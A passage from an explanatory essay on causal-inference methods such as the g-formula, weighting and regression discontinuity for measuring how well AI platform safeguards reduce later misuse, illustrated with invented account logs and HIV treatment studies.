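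The adjusted analysis misses the effect of the first safeguard, which cut the share of flagged accounts from 60% to 20%. Unflagged accounts do far less harm later, so this reduced later harm. But the analysis compares only accounts with the same flag status and the same second decision. Among those, accounts that started with the safeguard do exactly as much later harm as accounts that started without it. The analysis therefore attributes the whole 5.2 to the second decision and nothing to the first.

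The figure of 5.2 is a correct estimate of how much the second decision alone changes later harm, on average, given the flags that accounts already have. A company deciding whether to switch a safeguard on today may need only that estimate, but it is a mistake to report it as the benefit of having had the safeguard on all along.

Leaving the flag out of the analysis doesn't help, because the result is again the raw comparison of 6.2 with 6.5. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) describe the general dilemma in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. Analysts have to adjust for a condition that influences later treatment, but they should not use the standard methods to do so if earlier treatment has changed that condition.

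### A false link through an unseen cause

Adjustment has a second fault. It can make a safeguard appear to affect later harm when it doesn't. Suppose, in a variation of the example, that half of the accounts belong to a coordinated attack campaign that the company doesn't know about. Campaign accounts average 20 cases of later harm and other accounts average 4, with or without the safeguard. The safeguard's only effect is to prevent some flags in the first month. Without it, 90% of campaign accounts and 30% of the others get a flag. With it, 40% of campaign accounts and none of the others do. Overall, 60% of accounts get flags without the safeguard and 20% with it, as before.

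Flagged accounts that started with the safeguard all belong to the campaign, so they average 20 cases. Only three quarters of the flagged accounts that started without it belong to the campaign, so they average 16. The useless safeguard therefore seems to add 4 cases. Unflagged accounts show the same difference, with averages of 10 and 6. Since the error is +4 in both groups, no way of averaging them can remove it.

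The false link arises because what an analyst can infer from a flag, or from its absence, depends on whether the safeguard was on. An account that gets a flag despite the safeguard is very likely to be part of the campaign. An account that avoids a flag while the safeguard is on may also be part of it, since the safeguard could have prevented the flag. Epidemiologists call a variable like the flag a *collider* because two other variables, here the safeguard and the campaign, both affect it. Comparing accounts with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

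In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) work through a similar case with 32,000 hypothetical HIV patients and a treatment that has no effect on their later health score. In a raw comparison, patients who always took the treatment score 13.3 points worse than those who never did. When the comparison is adjusted by matching patients with equal values of an immune cell measure, the treated patients still score 8 points worse. Hernán and Robins add that regression fails for the same reason, since it also compares patients with equal values of the measure.

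### Working forward instead

With the *g-formula*, an analyst first works out how many accounts would have flags under each strategy, then averages later harm over those flags. For two decisions, the formula is

E[*Y*(*a*₀, *a*₁)] = Σₗ E[*Y* | *A*₀ = *a*₀, *L*₁ = *l*, *A*₁ = *a*₁] × P(*L*₁ = *l* | *A*₀ = *a*₀).

The left side is the average later harm if every account had *a*₀ in the first month and *a*₁ in the second. The right side sums over the two values of the flag. For each value, it multiplies the average harm in the log among accounts with that flag value and that safeguard history by the share of accounts starting with *a*₀ that have that flag value.

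If the safeguard is always on, 80% of accounts have no flag and average 2 cases, while 20% have a flag and average 10:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

If it is never on, 40% have no flag and average 4 cases, while 60% have a flag and average 20:

0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 20 = 13.6.

The true reduction is therefore 10.0 cases per account. This calculation uses the same averages that gave 5.2 after ordinary adjustment and differs only in the share of accounts with flags. Ordinary adjustment uses 40% for both strategies, whereas the g-formula uses 20% for one and 60% for the other. In the variation with the unseen campaign, the g-formula gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 for always on and 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 6 = 12 for never on, which correctly shows no effect.

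The same log can be used to estimate the effects of other strategies. Using the safeguard only in the first month leaves 7.2 cases per account, and using it only in the second leaves 6.8. The reductions, 6.4 and 6.8, add up to more than the 10.0 from using it in both months, because the safeguard in each month has less harm left to prevent when it is also used in the other. Under a threshold rule, the company would start with the safeguard off and switch it on only for flagged accounts, which leaves 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 cases per account. Always having the safeguard on would prevent another 4.0 cases per account, but it would restrict every account, including those that would never have had a flag.

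### Why the formula works

The derivation has four steps, starting from E[*Y*(*a*₀, *a*₁)], the average the company wants to know.

1. The company chose the first half of the accounts without regard to their conduct, so the accounts that started with *a*₀ are like all the others. Their average under the strategy, E[*Y*(*a*₀, *a*₁) | *A*₀ = *a*₀], equals the average for everyone.
2. The analyst splits those accounts by flag. Their average is then Σₗ E[*Y*(*a*₀, *a*₁) | *A*₀ = *a*₀, *L*₁ = *l*] × P(*L*₁ = *l* | *A*₀ = *a*₀). This step is only arithmetic.
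3. Among accounts with the same start and the same flag status, the second decision had nothing to do with how much harm they would go on to do. The analyst can therefore look only at those that got *a*₁, provided there are some.
4. Those accounts really did have *a*₀ and then *a*₁, so the log shows their *Y*(*a*₀, *a*₁), which is simply *Y*.

The third step still holds if an unseen cause, like the attack campaign, affects both flags and later harm, as long as that cause influences the company's decisions only through the flag. If the first decision also depends on an earlier record, *L*₀, the analyst has to average over that too.

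With more than two periods, the same reasoning repeats. If a bar stands for a whole history, the general formula is

E[*Y*(*ā*)] = Σ E[*Y* | *Ā* = *ā*, *L̄* = *l̄*] × Πₖ P(*L*ₖ = *l*ₖ | earlier safeguards and conditions).

The sum covers every possible history of conditions, and the product is the probability of each history under the strategy. For a threshold rule, the analyst fills in each period's safeguard by applying the rule to the history so far.

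The epidemiologist James Robins introduced the g-formula in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, to study the health of workers exposed to dangerous substances. People who become disabled tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. Leaving work is therefore a sign of a higher risk of death and also determines later exposure. If earlier exposure makes workers more likely to leave, standard analyses can underestimate the danger whether or not they adjust for leaving. Robins reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found that arsenic increased deaths from all causes and from lung cancer, effects that standard methods had failed to detect.

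### From a small table to a real log

An analyst can apply the two-period formula by hand because the table has only eight rows. A year of weekly decisions allows about 4.5 quadrillion on-off sequences, far more than the number of accounts in any log, so the analyst has to use statistical models that combine data from similar histories.

*gfoRmula* (Lin, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) describes free software that applies the g-formula by simulation. The analyst fits one set of models for how conditions such as flags change from one period to the next, and another for the final outcome. Starting from the real accounts, the program sets the first safeguard according to the strategy being tested, draws the next flags from the model, sets the next safeguard, and continues until the last period. It then averages the predicted outcomes to estimate the harm under that strategy. The analyst repeats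 this for a second strategy and compares the two estimates to get the effect.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on those models. Under treatment-confounder feedback, if a treatment has no effect, the usual simple models generally cannot all be correct. An analyst might then find an effect where none exists, a problem that Hernán and Robins call the g-null paradox. They note that researchers using the method have nonetheless reported null results.

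### Weighting the accounts

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives the same answer by a different method. The analyst works out how likely each account was to get the safeguard history it had, given its flag, instead of predicting how flags would develop. The analyst then weights each account in inverse proportion to that probability, so an account with an unlikely history represents many similar accounts that had a different one.

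| Strategy | Flag | Accounts | Probability of this safeguard history | Weight | Accounts after weighting | Average later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Yes | 90 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 2.22 | 200 | 10 |
| Always on | No | 80 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 10 | 800 | 2 |
| Never on | Yes | 30 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 20 | 600 | 20 |
| Never on | No | 160 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 2.5 | 400 | 4 |

After weighting, each strategy has 1,000 accounts. Flags appear on 20% of them under always on and on 60% under never on, the same shares the g-formula uses. The averages are again 3.6 and 13.6. The company's two decisions reduced the 200 always-on accounts with flags to the 90 in the log, and dividing by 0.45 undoes that reduction. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* shows algebraically that the two methods are equivalent for any pair of treatments.

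The g-formula and weighting are equivalent when the analyst can calculate every average directly from the data. In a large log, the g-formula needs models of flags and later harm, while weighting needs a model of the company's decisions. Hernán and Robins therefore recommend using both. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the models is wrong, although agreement doesn't prove that both methods' models are right.

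Very large weights are risky because a few unusual accounts could change the result. In the table, 30 accounts stand in for 600. Analysts often use *stabilised* weights, multiplying each weight by the probability of the account's safeguard history, calculated without regard to flags. This lowers the largest weight in the table from 20 to 3.8 and leaves both averages unchanged.

### Marginal structural models

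When there are many possible strategies, analysts usually combine weighting with a *marginal structural model*, an equation for the average outcome under each strategy. The word "structural" means that the equation describes what would happen if everyone followed a strategy, as opposed to what happened to those who did. The word "marginal" means that it covers the average under each strategy separately, without describing how one account's outcomes under different strategies are related. A simple version for the two-period example is

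E[*Y*(*a*₀, *a*₁)] = β₀ + β₁(*a*₀ + *a*₁),

where β₁ is the change in later harm for each month with the safeguard. Flags do not appear in the equation. The analyst uses them only to calculate the weights, then fits the equation to the weighted accounts. This avoids the dilemma that Robins and colleagues describe, because the analyst takes account of the flags without comparing accounts that have the same flag status.

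Fitting the equation to the example with the unstabilised weights gives β₀ = 12.8 and β₁ = −5.0. The fitted equation gives the correct difference of 10.0 cases between always and never having the safeguard. But it predicts 12.8, 7.8 and 2.8 cases for zero, one and two months with the safeguard, when the true averages are 13.6, about 7 and 3.6. The equation gives each month the same effect, but in the example the second month reduces cases by less than the first. Adding a third term for accounts with the safeguard in both months would account for this difference.

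Marginal structural models are more common in medicine than the g-formula. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a 2025 review, found them in 40% of the applied studies it covered and the simulation form of the g-formula in 9%. For AI safeguards, analysts may well prefer the g-formula. Marginal structural models are best suited to strategies that an analyst can write down in advance, such as "on every month". A developer will often want to compare threshold rules, in which each decision depends on what has happened so far, and the g-formula handles these directly. Weighting can handle them too, but Hernán and Robins point out that stabilised weights do not work for such rules.

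### The zidovudine study

The best-known demonstration of these methods concerns zidovudine (AZT), an early HIV drug. Doctors tended to prescribe it to patients whose count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was falling. A low count predicts death, and zidovudine in turn affects the count. The drug, the count and death are therefore related in much the same way as the safeguard, the flag and later harm.

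Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, followed 2,178 HIV-positive men in four areas of the United States. None of them had an AIDS-defining illness or was taking antiretroviral drugs at the start. The men came for examinations and blood tests every six months. Over a median of 69 months, 1,296 of them started zidovudine and 750 died. The study estimated the ratio of the death rate on zidovudine to the death rate off it in four ways:

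| Analysis | Death rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for condition at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Adjusted in the ordinary way for changing condition | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Weighted, with a marginal structural model | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The unadjusted figure suggests zidovudine more than tripled the death rate. Adjusting for the men's initial condition removes only part of this bias, because doctors also responded to later changes in the men's health. The weighted analysis suggests the drug lowered the death rate by roughly a quarter.

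Ordinary adjustment for changing conditions gives 0.4, which suggests a much larger benefit, but Hernán and colleagues explain that this figure does not measure any effect of zidovudine. The model adjusted for conditions that earlier treatment had changed but left out the earlier treatment itself, which can exaggerate the benefit. For example, a man's red blood cell count may be low because zidovudine has caused anaemia, or because his bone marrow is failing, which makes him more likely to die. Among men with equally low counts, those who had taken the drug are more likely to have healthy marrow, so the drug looks more protective than it is.

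The error went the other way in the example with the unseen campaign, where the safeguard made flags rarer and adjustment made it look harmful. A safeguard that increased flags, perhaps because it came with closer monitoring, could look better than it is, as zidovudine did. An analyst who adjusts in the ordinary way therefore cannot assume that the result understates the safeguard's benefit.

The weighted estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.96 before rounding. With unstabilised weights, the estimate hardly changed but the interval widened to 0.54 to 1.05, which includes 1 (no effect). Two years into the study, the least likely treatment history had an estimated probability of 0.002, so its unstabilised weight was 500. The largest stabilised weight was 6.67. Hernán and colleagues also had to assume that their records covered every condition that influenced both treatment and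 survival. They acknowledged that this is never exactly true and that their assumptions "may seem heroic", but said that standard methods require even stronger ones.

### Recording every reason for the decision

The third step of the derivation requires that, among accounts with the same recorded history, the company's decision was unrelated to how much harm those accounts would go on to do. Epidemiologists call this *sequential exchangeability*, or "no unmeasured confounding". In the HIV study, doctors based their decisions largely on symptoms and blood counts, which the researchers also had. But a developer's staff may act because a journalist or regulator has asked about a group of accounts, and they may not record that in the incident log.

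Another invented variation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of the flagged accounts belong to a scam that the press has reported. These accounts would average 30 cases of later harm without the safeguard and 15 with it, compared with 10 and 5 for the other flagged accounts. The averages for all flagged accounts would still be 20 and 10. Staff who have read the reports put the safeguard on 98% of the publicised accounts and 82% of the others, still 90% overall. The few flagged accounts without the safeguard are now mostly unpublicised ones, which have less harm, so they average 12 cases instead of 20.

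An analyst who doesn't know about the press reports would then calculate 8.8 cases for never on instead of 13.6, and 3.7 for always on instead of 3.6. The estimated reduction is 5.1, about half the true 10.0. If the company had recorded which accounts the press had written about, the analyst could have treated publicity as a second condition alongside the flag and got the right answer.

An analyst could not detect this error from the log because, as Hernán and Robins stress, no analysis of the data can show that the recorded conditions are sufficient. The analyst can only ask the people who made the decisions what they knew, then calculate how strong an unrecorded reason would have to be to change the conclusion. A developer can make this much easier by writing down the reason for each decision at the time, including press enquiries, contact from regulators and the reviewer's impression of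 the conversation. The reviewer's impression matters because staff at a company such as OpenAI read flagged conversations in context before deciding what to do, and may notice signs of danger that the flag does not capture.

The analyst doesn't need to record every reason an account did or didn't get the safeguard. If staff left some flagged accounts alone only because they had a backlog that day, and the backlog was unrelated to how those users behaved, ignoring it causes no bias. Such backlogs are useful because they leave some flagged accounts without the safeguard, which the analyst can compare with those that got it.

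The log also has to show which accounts actually had the safeguard, and when. Past safeguards affect later flags and later decisions, so analysts need to adjust for them as well. Hernán and Robins warn that even random errors in the record of past treatment can make a useless treatment appear to have an effect. For example, a company might record that it switched a filter on for everybody on Monday when some users kept an unfiltered version of the app until Friday. Developers also switch safeguards off more often than patients stopped taking the HIV drug. Hernán and colleagues could assume, for simplicity, that men stayed on zidovudine once they started it, but a developer would also have to record and model the reasons for lifting a restriction.

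### Having accounts to compare

*Overlap*, or positivity, requires that the safeguard was sometimes on and sometimes off in every relevant situation. In the example, the company left 10% of flagged accounts without the safeguard, and the estimate for never turning the safeguard on depends heavily on 30 of those accounts. If one of the 30 had produced 60 cases instead of 20, the estimate would have risen from 13.6 to 14.4.

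Suppose the company had been stricter and left only 1% of flagged accounts alone. Three accounts would then stand in for 600, and the same 40 extra cases from one of them would raise the estimate from 13.6 to 21.6. The estimate of the rule's effect would be much less reliable, even though the company would have a more accurate record of the rule itself.

Robins and colleagues warn against using marginal structural models where some condition fully determines whether someone is treated. For example, people who are off work cannot be exposed to a factory's chemicals. Similarly, under a strictly enforced threshold rule, every account over the limit gets the safeguard. The problem is likely to be worst for the most serious misuse. A company may tolerate some delay in dealing with spam, but it will try to act on every account that shows signs of planning violence, leaving almost no untreated flagged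 accounts for comparison.

### Deciding what "on" means

The final step of the derivation replaces *Y*(*a*₀, *a*₁) with the harm recorded in the log. This works only if "on" has a definite meaning, a condition epidemiologists call *consistency*. An account restriction might be a warning, a one-day pause or a permanent ban. If the log records all three as "restricted", the analyst can estimate only the average effect of the mixture the company used. That average is a poor guide to what would happen if the company banned everyone, and it can change from month to month if staff issue more warnings and fewer bans. The same problem arises when engineers update a filter without changing its name.

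"Off" needs a definition too. Accounts without the extra safeguard usually still have the model's built-in refusals and the platform's ordinary filters, so the estimate measures what the safeguard adds to those protections. If the company strengthens the ordinary filters halfway through the period, the meaning of "off" changes. Harm from one account may also depend on other users' safeguards. For example, if a banned user moves to a friend's account, the ban affects later harm from the friend's account. Epidemiologists call this *interference*, and the formulas above assume that it does not occur.

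## What can be learned when a fixed threshold decides everything

The g-formula requires the log to contain every reason for the decision to switch on the safeguard. This is easy when a company follows its threshold rule without exception. If the safeguard comes on for every flagged account and for no others, the flag is the only reason, and nothing else that staff know can bias the estimate. But the same rule makes it impossible to meet the g-formula's requirement of overlap. No flagged account ever goes without the safeguard, so no one can tell from the log what flagged accounts would do without it.

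A longer log doesn't fix the lack of overlap that an exact rule creates. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, distinguish practical failures of overlap, where the data contain few cases of some combination of treatment and circumstances, from structural ones, where the combination can't occur at all. A company that leaves 1% of flagged accounts alone has a practical problem and can wait for more cases. Under an exact rule, no flagged account is left alone, so the problem is structural.

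### The two-period example with an exact rule

Suppose the company in the two-period example makes its first decision as before, but in the second month puts the safeguard on every flagged account and no unflagged one. All the other invented numbers stay the same, and the log looks like this:

| Safeguard at first (*A*₀) | Flag (*L*₁) | Safeguard later (*A*₁) | Accounts | Average later harm (*Y*) |
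|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | No | Off | 400 | 4 |
| On | No | On | 0 | Unknown |
| On | Yes | Off | 0 | Unknown |
| On | Yes | On | 100 | 10 |
| Off | No | Off | 200 | 4 |
| Off | No | On | 0 | Unknown |
| Off | Yes | Off | 0 | Unknown |
| Off | Yes | On | 300 | 10 |

Whichever way an account started, two combinations are now empty: flagged without the safeguard and unflagged with it. The company can still work out average harm under two strategies. Starting with the safeguard on and then following the rule gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 cases per account. Starting with it off and then following the rule gives 7.6, as before. These estimates are sound because overlap, as Lin and colleagues define it, is required of one strategy at a time. The log needs to contain only the decisions the strategy calls for, in the situations it can lead to.

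"Never on" calls for leaving flagged accounts alone, which the company never did. Let *x* be the average later harm that flagged accounts would do if they had no safeguard in either month. Average harm under never on is then

0.4 × 4 + 0.6*x* = 1.6 + 0.6*x*.

"Always on" has a gap too. If *z* is the average for unflagged accounts with the safeguard in both months, average harm is 0.8*z* + 0.2 × 10 = 2 + 0.8*z*. The reduction from always on rather than never on is therefore

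(1.6 + 0.6*x*) − (2 + 0.8*z*) = 0.6*x* − 0.8*z* − 0.4.

To go further, the analyst has to assume something about *x* and *z*, and one fairly mild assumption is that the safeguard never raises later harm. Flagged accounts average 10 cases with the safeguard, so they would average at least 10 without it, which means *x* ≥ 10. Unflagged accounts average 4 without it, so they would average at most 4 with it, which means *z* ≤ 4. The reduction is smallest when *x* = 10 and *z* = 4, which gives 6 − 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.4 cases per account. This is also the difference between the average of 7.6 for starting off and following the rule and the average of 5.2 for starting on and following it, because under the assumption accounts would average at least 7.6 cases if the safeguard were never on and at most 5.2 if it were always on.

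The true reduction in the example is 10.0, so the bound is correct but loose. The log provides no upper limit on the reduction, because *x* could be any number above 10. If some other control stopped every account at 40 cases a month, *x* could be at most 40 and *z* at least 0, and the reduction would lie between 2.4 and 23.6. Without the assumption that the safeguard never raises harm, the same cap would give a range from an increase of 32.4 cases to a reduction of 23.6.

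Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, give a general method for calculating such ranges over any number of periods. Where the data never contain some combination of condition and treatment, they allow every outcome the analyst has declared possible. They then work backwards from the last period to find the lowest and highest average outcome under a strategy. When the data contain every combination, both averages equal the g-formula's answer. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that their ranges are as narrow as their assumptions and the data permit, so a company that wants a narrower range has to assume more. The assumption that a safeguard never raises harm is plausible for a filter but less so for a ban, which might provoke a user into opening several new accounts.

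### Estimates that software will produce anyway

An analyst who didn't notice the empty rows in this log could run the standard methods and get a wrong answer. The only accounts that never had the safeguard are the 200 unflagged ones that started without it. Their safeguard history had a probability of 0.5, so inverse-probability weighting gives each a weight of 2, and together they represent 400 accounts with an average of 4 cases. No account represents the 600 that would have flags. The only accounts that always had the safeguard are 100 flagged ones, which represent 200 accounts with an average of 10 cases. The safeguard therefore seems to raise harm from 4 cases to 10. The analyst can catch this error by adding up the weights for each strategy, which should total 1,000 but total only 400 and 200.

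The g-formula needs a value for *x*, which a fitted model can provide by extrapolation. Suppose that accounts are flagged when their risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, reaches 50. Half of the unflagged accounts score 20 and average 2 cases, the other half score 40 and average 6, and all the flagged accounts score 60. A linear model adds 4 cases for every 20 points, so it predicts that flagged accounts would average 10 cases without the safeguard. A model in which harm rises by a constant proportion triples it every 20 points, so it predicts 18. Average harm under never on is then 7.6 with the first model and 12.4 with the second. Both models fit the unflagged accounts perfectly, but the first implies that the safeguard has no effect on flagged accounts, and the second implies that it cuts their harm by 44%. The true value of *x* is 20, so both models underestimate it.

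Koo and colleagues replace this kind of extrapolation with a stated limit on how fast average harm can change between situations in the data and those outside it. Their method is for treatments that come in doses, but a similar limit can be used here. If harm without the safeguard can change by at most half a case per point of risk score, accounts scoring 60 can average at most 10 cases more than those scoring 40, so *x* is at most 16. If it can change by a whole case per point, *x* is at most 26. If we also assume that the safeguard never raises harm, average harm if the safeguard is never on lies between 7.6 and 11.2 with the first limit and between 7.6 and 17.2 with the second. Only the second range contains the true average, 13.6. The right limit can't be determined from the data, so Koo and colleagues advise varying it.

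They tried the method on pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among women in California's Salinas Valley. An ordinary analysis and the bounds led to different conclusions about whether one hypothetical reduction in exposure, which the data barely covered, would affect the women's risk.

### Comparing one threshold with another

A company that doesn't intend to remove a safeguard may only need to know whether to apply it sooner, not what would happen if it never applied it. A log can help with that if different products or periods had different thresholds. Suppose one chatbot restricts accounts at a score of 30 and a similar chatbot restricts them at 50. Accounts scoring from 30 to 49 are then restricted on the first chatbot but not the second, which restores overlap for those scores. Accounts scoring 50 or more are restricted on both, so the company still can't use the log to estimate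 what would happen if they were never restricted.

The comparison is fair only if accounts with the same record would behave alike on the two chatbots. If the company instead has one chatbot and lowered its threshold in March, the comparison mixes the effect of the new threshold with any background change between the earlier and later months.

HIV researchers spent years on a question of this form. Doctors used to delay antiretroviral drugs until a patient's CD4 count fell below some level, and guidelines disagreed about the level. The count falls over time, so starting at 500 cells per microlitre means starting earlier than at 350. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the dispute, describes a 2009 study of more than 17,000 patients in the United States and Canada that found a substantially higher risk of death among those who waited until their count was below 500. Critics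 objected that the study's methods favoured early treatment. According to an accompanying editorial, patients who chose to start early might also have differed in unmeasured ways that helped them survive.

Cain, Logan and colleagues (2011), in *When to initiate combined antiretroviral therapy to reduce mortality and AIDS-defining illness*, used records from the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, which combined data from European clinics and the US veterans' health system. Of 20,971 untreated patients with counts of at least 500, they analysed the 8,392 whose counts later fell to between 200 and 499. They compared thresholds with dynamic marginal structural models, a version of the weighting method for strategies that respond to a patient's condition. An untreated patient whose count has fallen to 400 has departed from the strategy of starting at 500 but is still following the strategy of starting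 at 350. The analysis can therefore use one patient's record for several thresholds, until the patient starts treatment too early or waits too long for each of them.

The death rate was almost the same when patients started at 350 as when they started at 500, with a ratio of 1.01 (95% interval, 0.84 to 1.22). For starting at 200 rather than 500, the ratio was 1.20 (0.97 to 1.48). The case for starting early was much clearer for AIDS-defining illness or death, with ratios of 1.38 (1.23 to 1.56) at 350 and 1.90 (1.67 to 2.15) at 200, again compared with 500. Cain and colleagues warned that some confounding might remain because patients were not randomly assigned a starting threshold.

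The START trial then randomised when people began treatment. *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy in Early Asymptomatic HIV Infection* (INSIGHT START Study Group, 2015) reports that researchers in 35 countries assigned 4,685 people with CD4 counts above 500 either to start at once or to wait until their count fell to 350 or they developed AIDS or another condition that called for treatment. After an average of three years, 42 people in the immediate group and 96 in the waiting group had died or become seriously ill, a hazard ratio of 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62). The trial's monitoring board recommended offering treatment to everyone. Only 33 people had died, too few to show whether early treatment reduced deaths.

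The trial confirmed the direction of the earlier finding on illness and suggested a larger benefit. Its ratio, when inverted, means that waiting more than doubled the rate of serious events, whereas Cain and colleagues found a 38% increase. The two figures measure different things. START counted heart attacks, cancers and other serious illnesses as well as AIDS, and its immediate group started with a median count of 651.

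A second analysis from the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, *Comparative effectiveness of immediate antiretroviral therapy versus CD4-based initiation in HIV-positive individuals*, used the g-formula on 55,826 patients. It estimated that waiting until the CD4 count fell below 350, rather than starting immediately, raised the seven-year risk of AIDS-defining illness or death by 20%. It also reported a smaller estimated benefit for AIDS than the randomised trials had found. Half of its patients had counts of 376 or less at diagnosis, and those already below 350 would have started at once under every strategy. That probably explains some of the gap, and confounding may explain some too. Unless a company in a similar position randomises its thresholds, comparing them using its log will give better evidence about which threshold is safer than about how much safer it is.

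Some harm from waiting may also continue after the wait ends. *Long term benefits from early antiretroviral therapy initiation* followed START's participants after the waiting group had been offered treatment. From 2016, both groups spent more than 94% of the time on treatment, but the hazard ratio was still 0.79 (0.60 to 1.04), compared with 0.47 before. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the evidence for lasting harm is not conclusive. A company comparing two thresholds should still keep counting harm after accounts have passed both.

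Users who know the limit can complicate the comparison by keeping just below it. If each chatbot's users have had time to learn its limit, comparing all accounts on the two chatbots correctly includes this behaviour in each threshold's effect. A g-formula simulation based on one chatbot's log does not capture how this behaviour would change with the threshold, because it assumes that users who face a limit of 50 would behave the same way under a limit of 30.

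When staff override the rule, the thresholds tend to look more alike than they are. In START, 30% of the people in the waiting group began treatment earlier than the protocol specified. Lodi, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *The per-protocol effect of immediate versus deferred antiretroviral therapy initiation*, used the g-formula to estimate that, if everyone had followed the protocol, the five-year risk of a serious event would have been 3.2% with immediate treatment and 7.0% with waiting. That difference of 3.8 percentage points is larger than the 3.1 between the groups as assigned, although the interval for the gap between the two differences (−0.35 to 2.35) includes zero. A company whose staff restrict some accounts before they reach the threshold could make the same correction, but only if it has recorded why staff stepped in.

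### Accounts on either side of the limit

An analyst can estimate a safeguard's effect from a single threshold by comparing only accounts close to it. With a threshold of 50, an account scoring 49 and one scoring 51 probably differ very little, but only the second gets the safeguard. If harm would have changed smoothly with the score without the safeguard, a sudden drop at 50 is the safeguard's effect at that score. This design, called *regression discontinuity*, benefits from the rule being exact. It doesn't require untreated accounts with high scores or a record of everything that influences harm.

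*Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* (Oldenburg, Seage and colleagues, 2018) compared regression discontinuity with weighting on the same patients. Until August 2011, clinics in part of KwaZulu-Natal offered HIV drugs to patients whose CD4 count was below 200 and asked the others to come back in about six months. In a raw comparison of 4,435 patients, treatment seemed to increase the death rate, with a ratio of 1.28 (1.08 to 1.51), because the clinics treated the sickest patients. Regression discontinuity gave a ratio of 0.59 (0.42 to 0.81) for being eligible and 0.56 (0.41 to 0.77) for starting treatment because of the rule. Weighting gave 0.49 (0.42 to 0.58) for starting treatment promptly.

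The agreement is encouraging because the two methods rest on different assumptions. Weighting was possible only because the clinics did not follow the rule exactly. The regression discontinuity figures above included every patient with a count up to 350, many of them far from the threshold. They therefore depended on correctly modelling how the death rate changes with the count. When Oldenburg and colleagues used only the 1,304 patients with counts between 150 and 250, the ratio for eligibility was similar, at 0.66, but the interval widened to 0.35 to 1.26.

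Online platforms can have far more cases near a threshold. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult Facebook users in the United States posted between June and August 2022. Facebook's software gives each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one threshold unless a viewer chooses to see all comments. If the comment scores above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and warns the author, and also bars repeat offenders from posting for a day.

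For each user and each comment thread, the researchers took the first comment within 0.05 of a threshold and counted what happened next. They gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold. The score did not decide everything, since Facebook might delete a lower-scoring comment after users reported it, and other systems might spare a higher-scoring one. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design:

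effect at the threshold = (jump in later harm) ÷ (jump in the share of comments deleted).

In an invented example, Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 90% of those just above it, and later rule-breaking drops by 0.08 cases per user at the threshold. The share of comments deleted rises by 0.8, so the effect of a deletion is −0.08 ÷ 0.8 = −0.1 cases per user. This is the average effect for comments that Facebook deletes only because their score is over the threshold. The design does not estimate the effect for comments that Facebook would have deleted or left up regardless of their score.

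Users whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next seven days. For first-time offenders, deletion reduced this by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced the number of comments they posted by 4.6, from about 13. Over 28 days, the effect on posting shrank to 2.0 fewer comments, with an interval that included zero, but these users still had 0.19 fewer comments hidden or deleted.

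In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, a deletion led to 0.95 fewer hidden or deleted comments later. Threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5 such comments. Most of that reduction remained when the researchers left out the original author's comments, so other people in the thread were behaving better too. They found no clear effect in longer threads.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on later behaviour in any setting. For first-time offenders over seven days, the confidence interval ruled out a reduction of more than about 0.01 hidden or deleted comments, so a lack of data does not explain the null result. Hiding may still protect the people who would otherwise have read the comment, but the study did not measure this.

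Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that these estimates apply only at the two thresholds. Hiding comments might change behaviour more if Facebook did it at a higher score. Because Facebook hides comments that fall just short of deletion, the study compares deletion with hiding instead of with doing nothing. An AI developer would face both limits. The effect of pausing accounts that barely qualify may be a poor guide to the effect of pausing the most dangerous users, and accounts that fall just short of a pause may already be under a milder restriction.

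The design also needs a finely graded score and many cases near the threshold. A developer that pauses accounts after three flagged chats can only compare accounts that have two flags with accounts that have three, and these may differ a good deal. The company that filters its whole chatbot when fraud passes 50 cases per 100,000 conversations has only 52 weeks of data a year, and few of those weeks will have rates close to 50.

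Accounts near the threshold can still tighten the lower bound on average harm under never on. Suppose that scores in the two-period example were more evenly spread, and that the unflagged accounts closest to the threshold averaged 12 cases without the safeguard. If harm without the safeguard does not fall as the score rises, flagged accounts would also average at least 12 without it. Average harm under never on would then be at least 1.6 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8, and the reduction from always on would be at least 3.6 instead of 2.4.

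### When users or staff work around the limit

Regression discontinuity is especially vulnerable to users who deliberately stay just below the limit. In another invented example, 100 accounts just below the limit average 12 later cases and 100 just above it average 6, so the safeguard prevents 6 cases per account. Another 50 determined users, who would otherwise have gone far over the limit, have learned to stop just short of it, and they average 24 later cases. With them included, the 150 accounts just below the limit average 16 cases, and the safeguard seems to prevent 10 per account.

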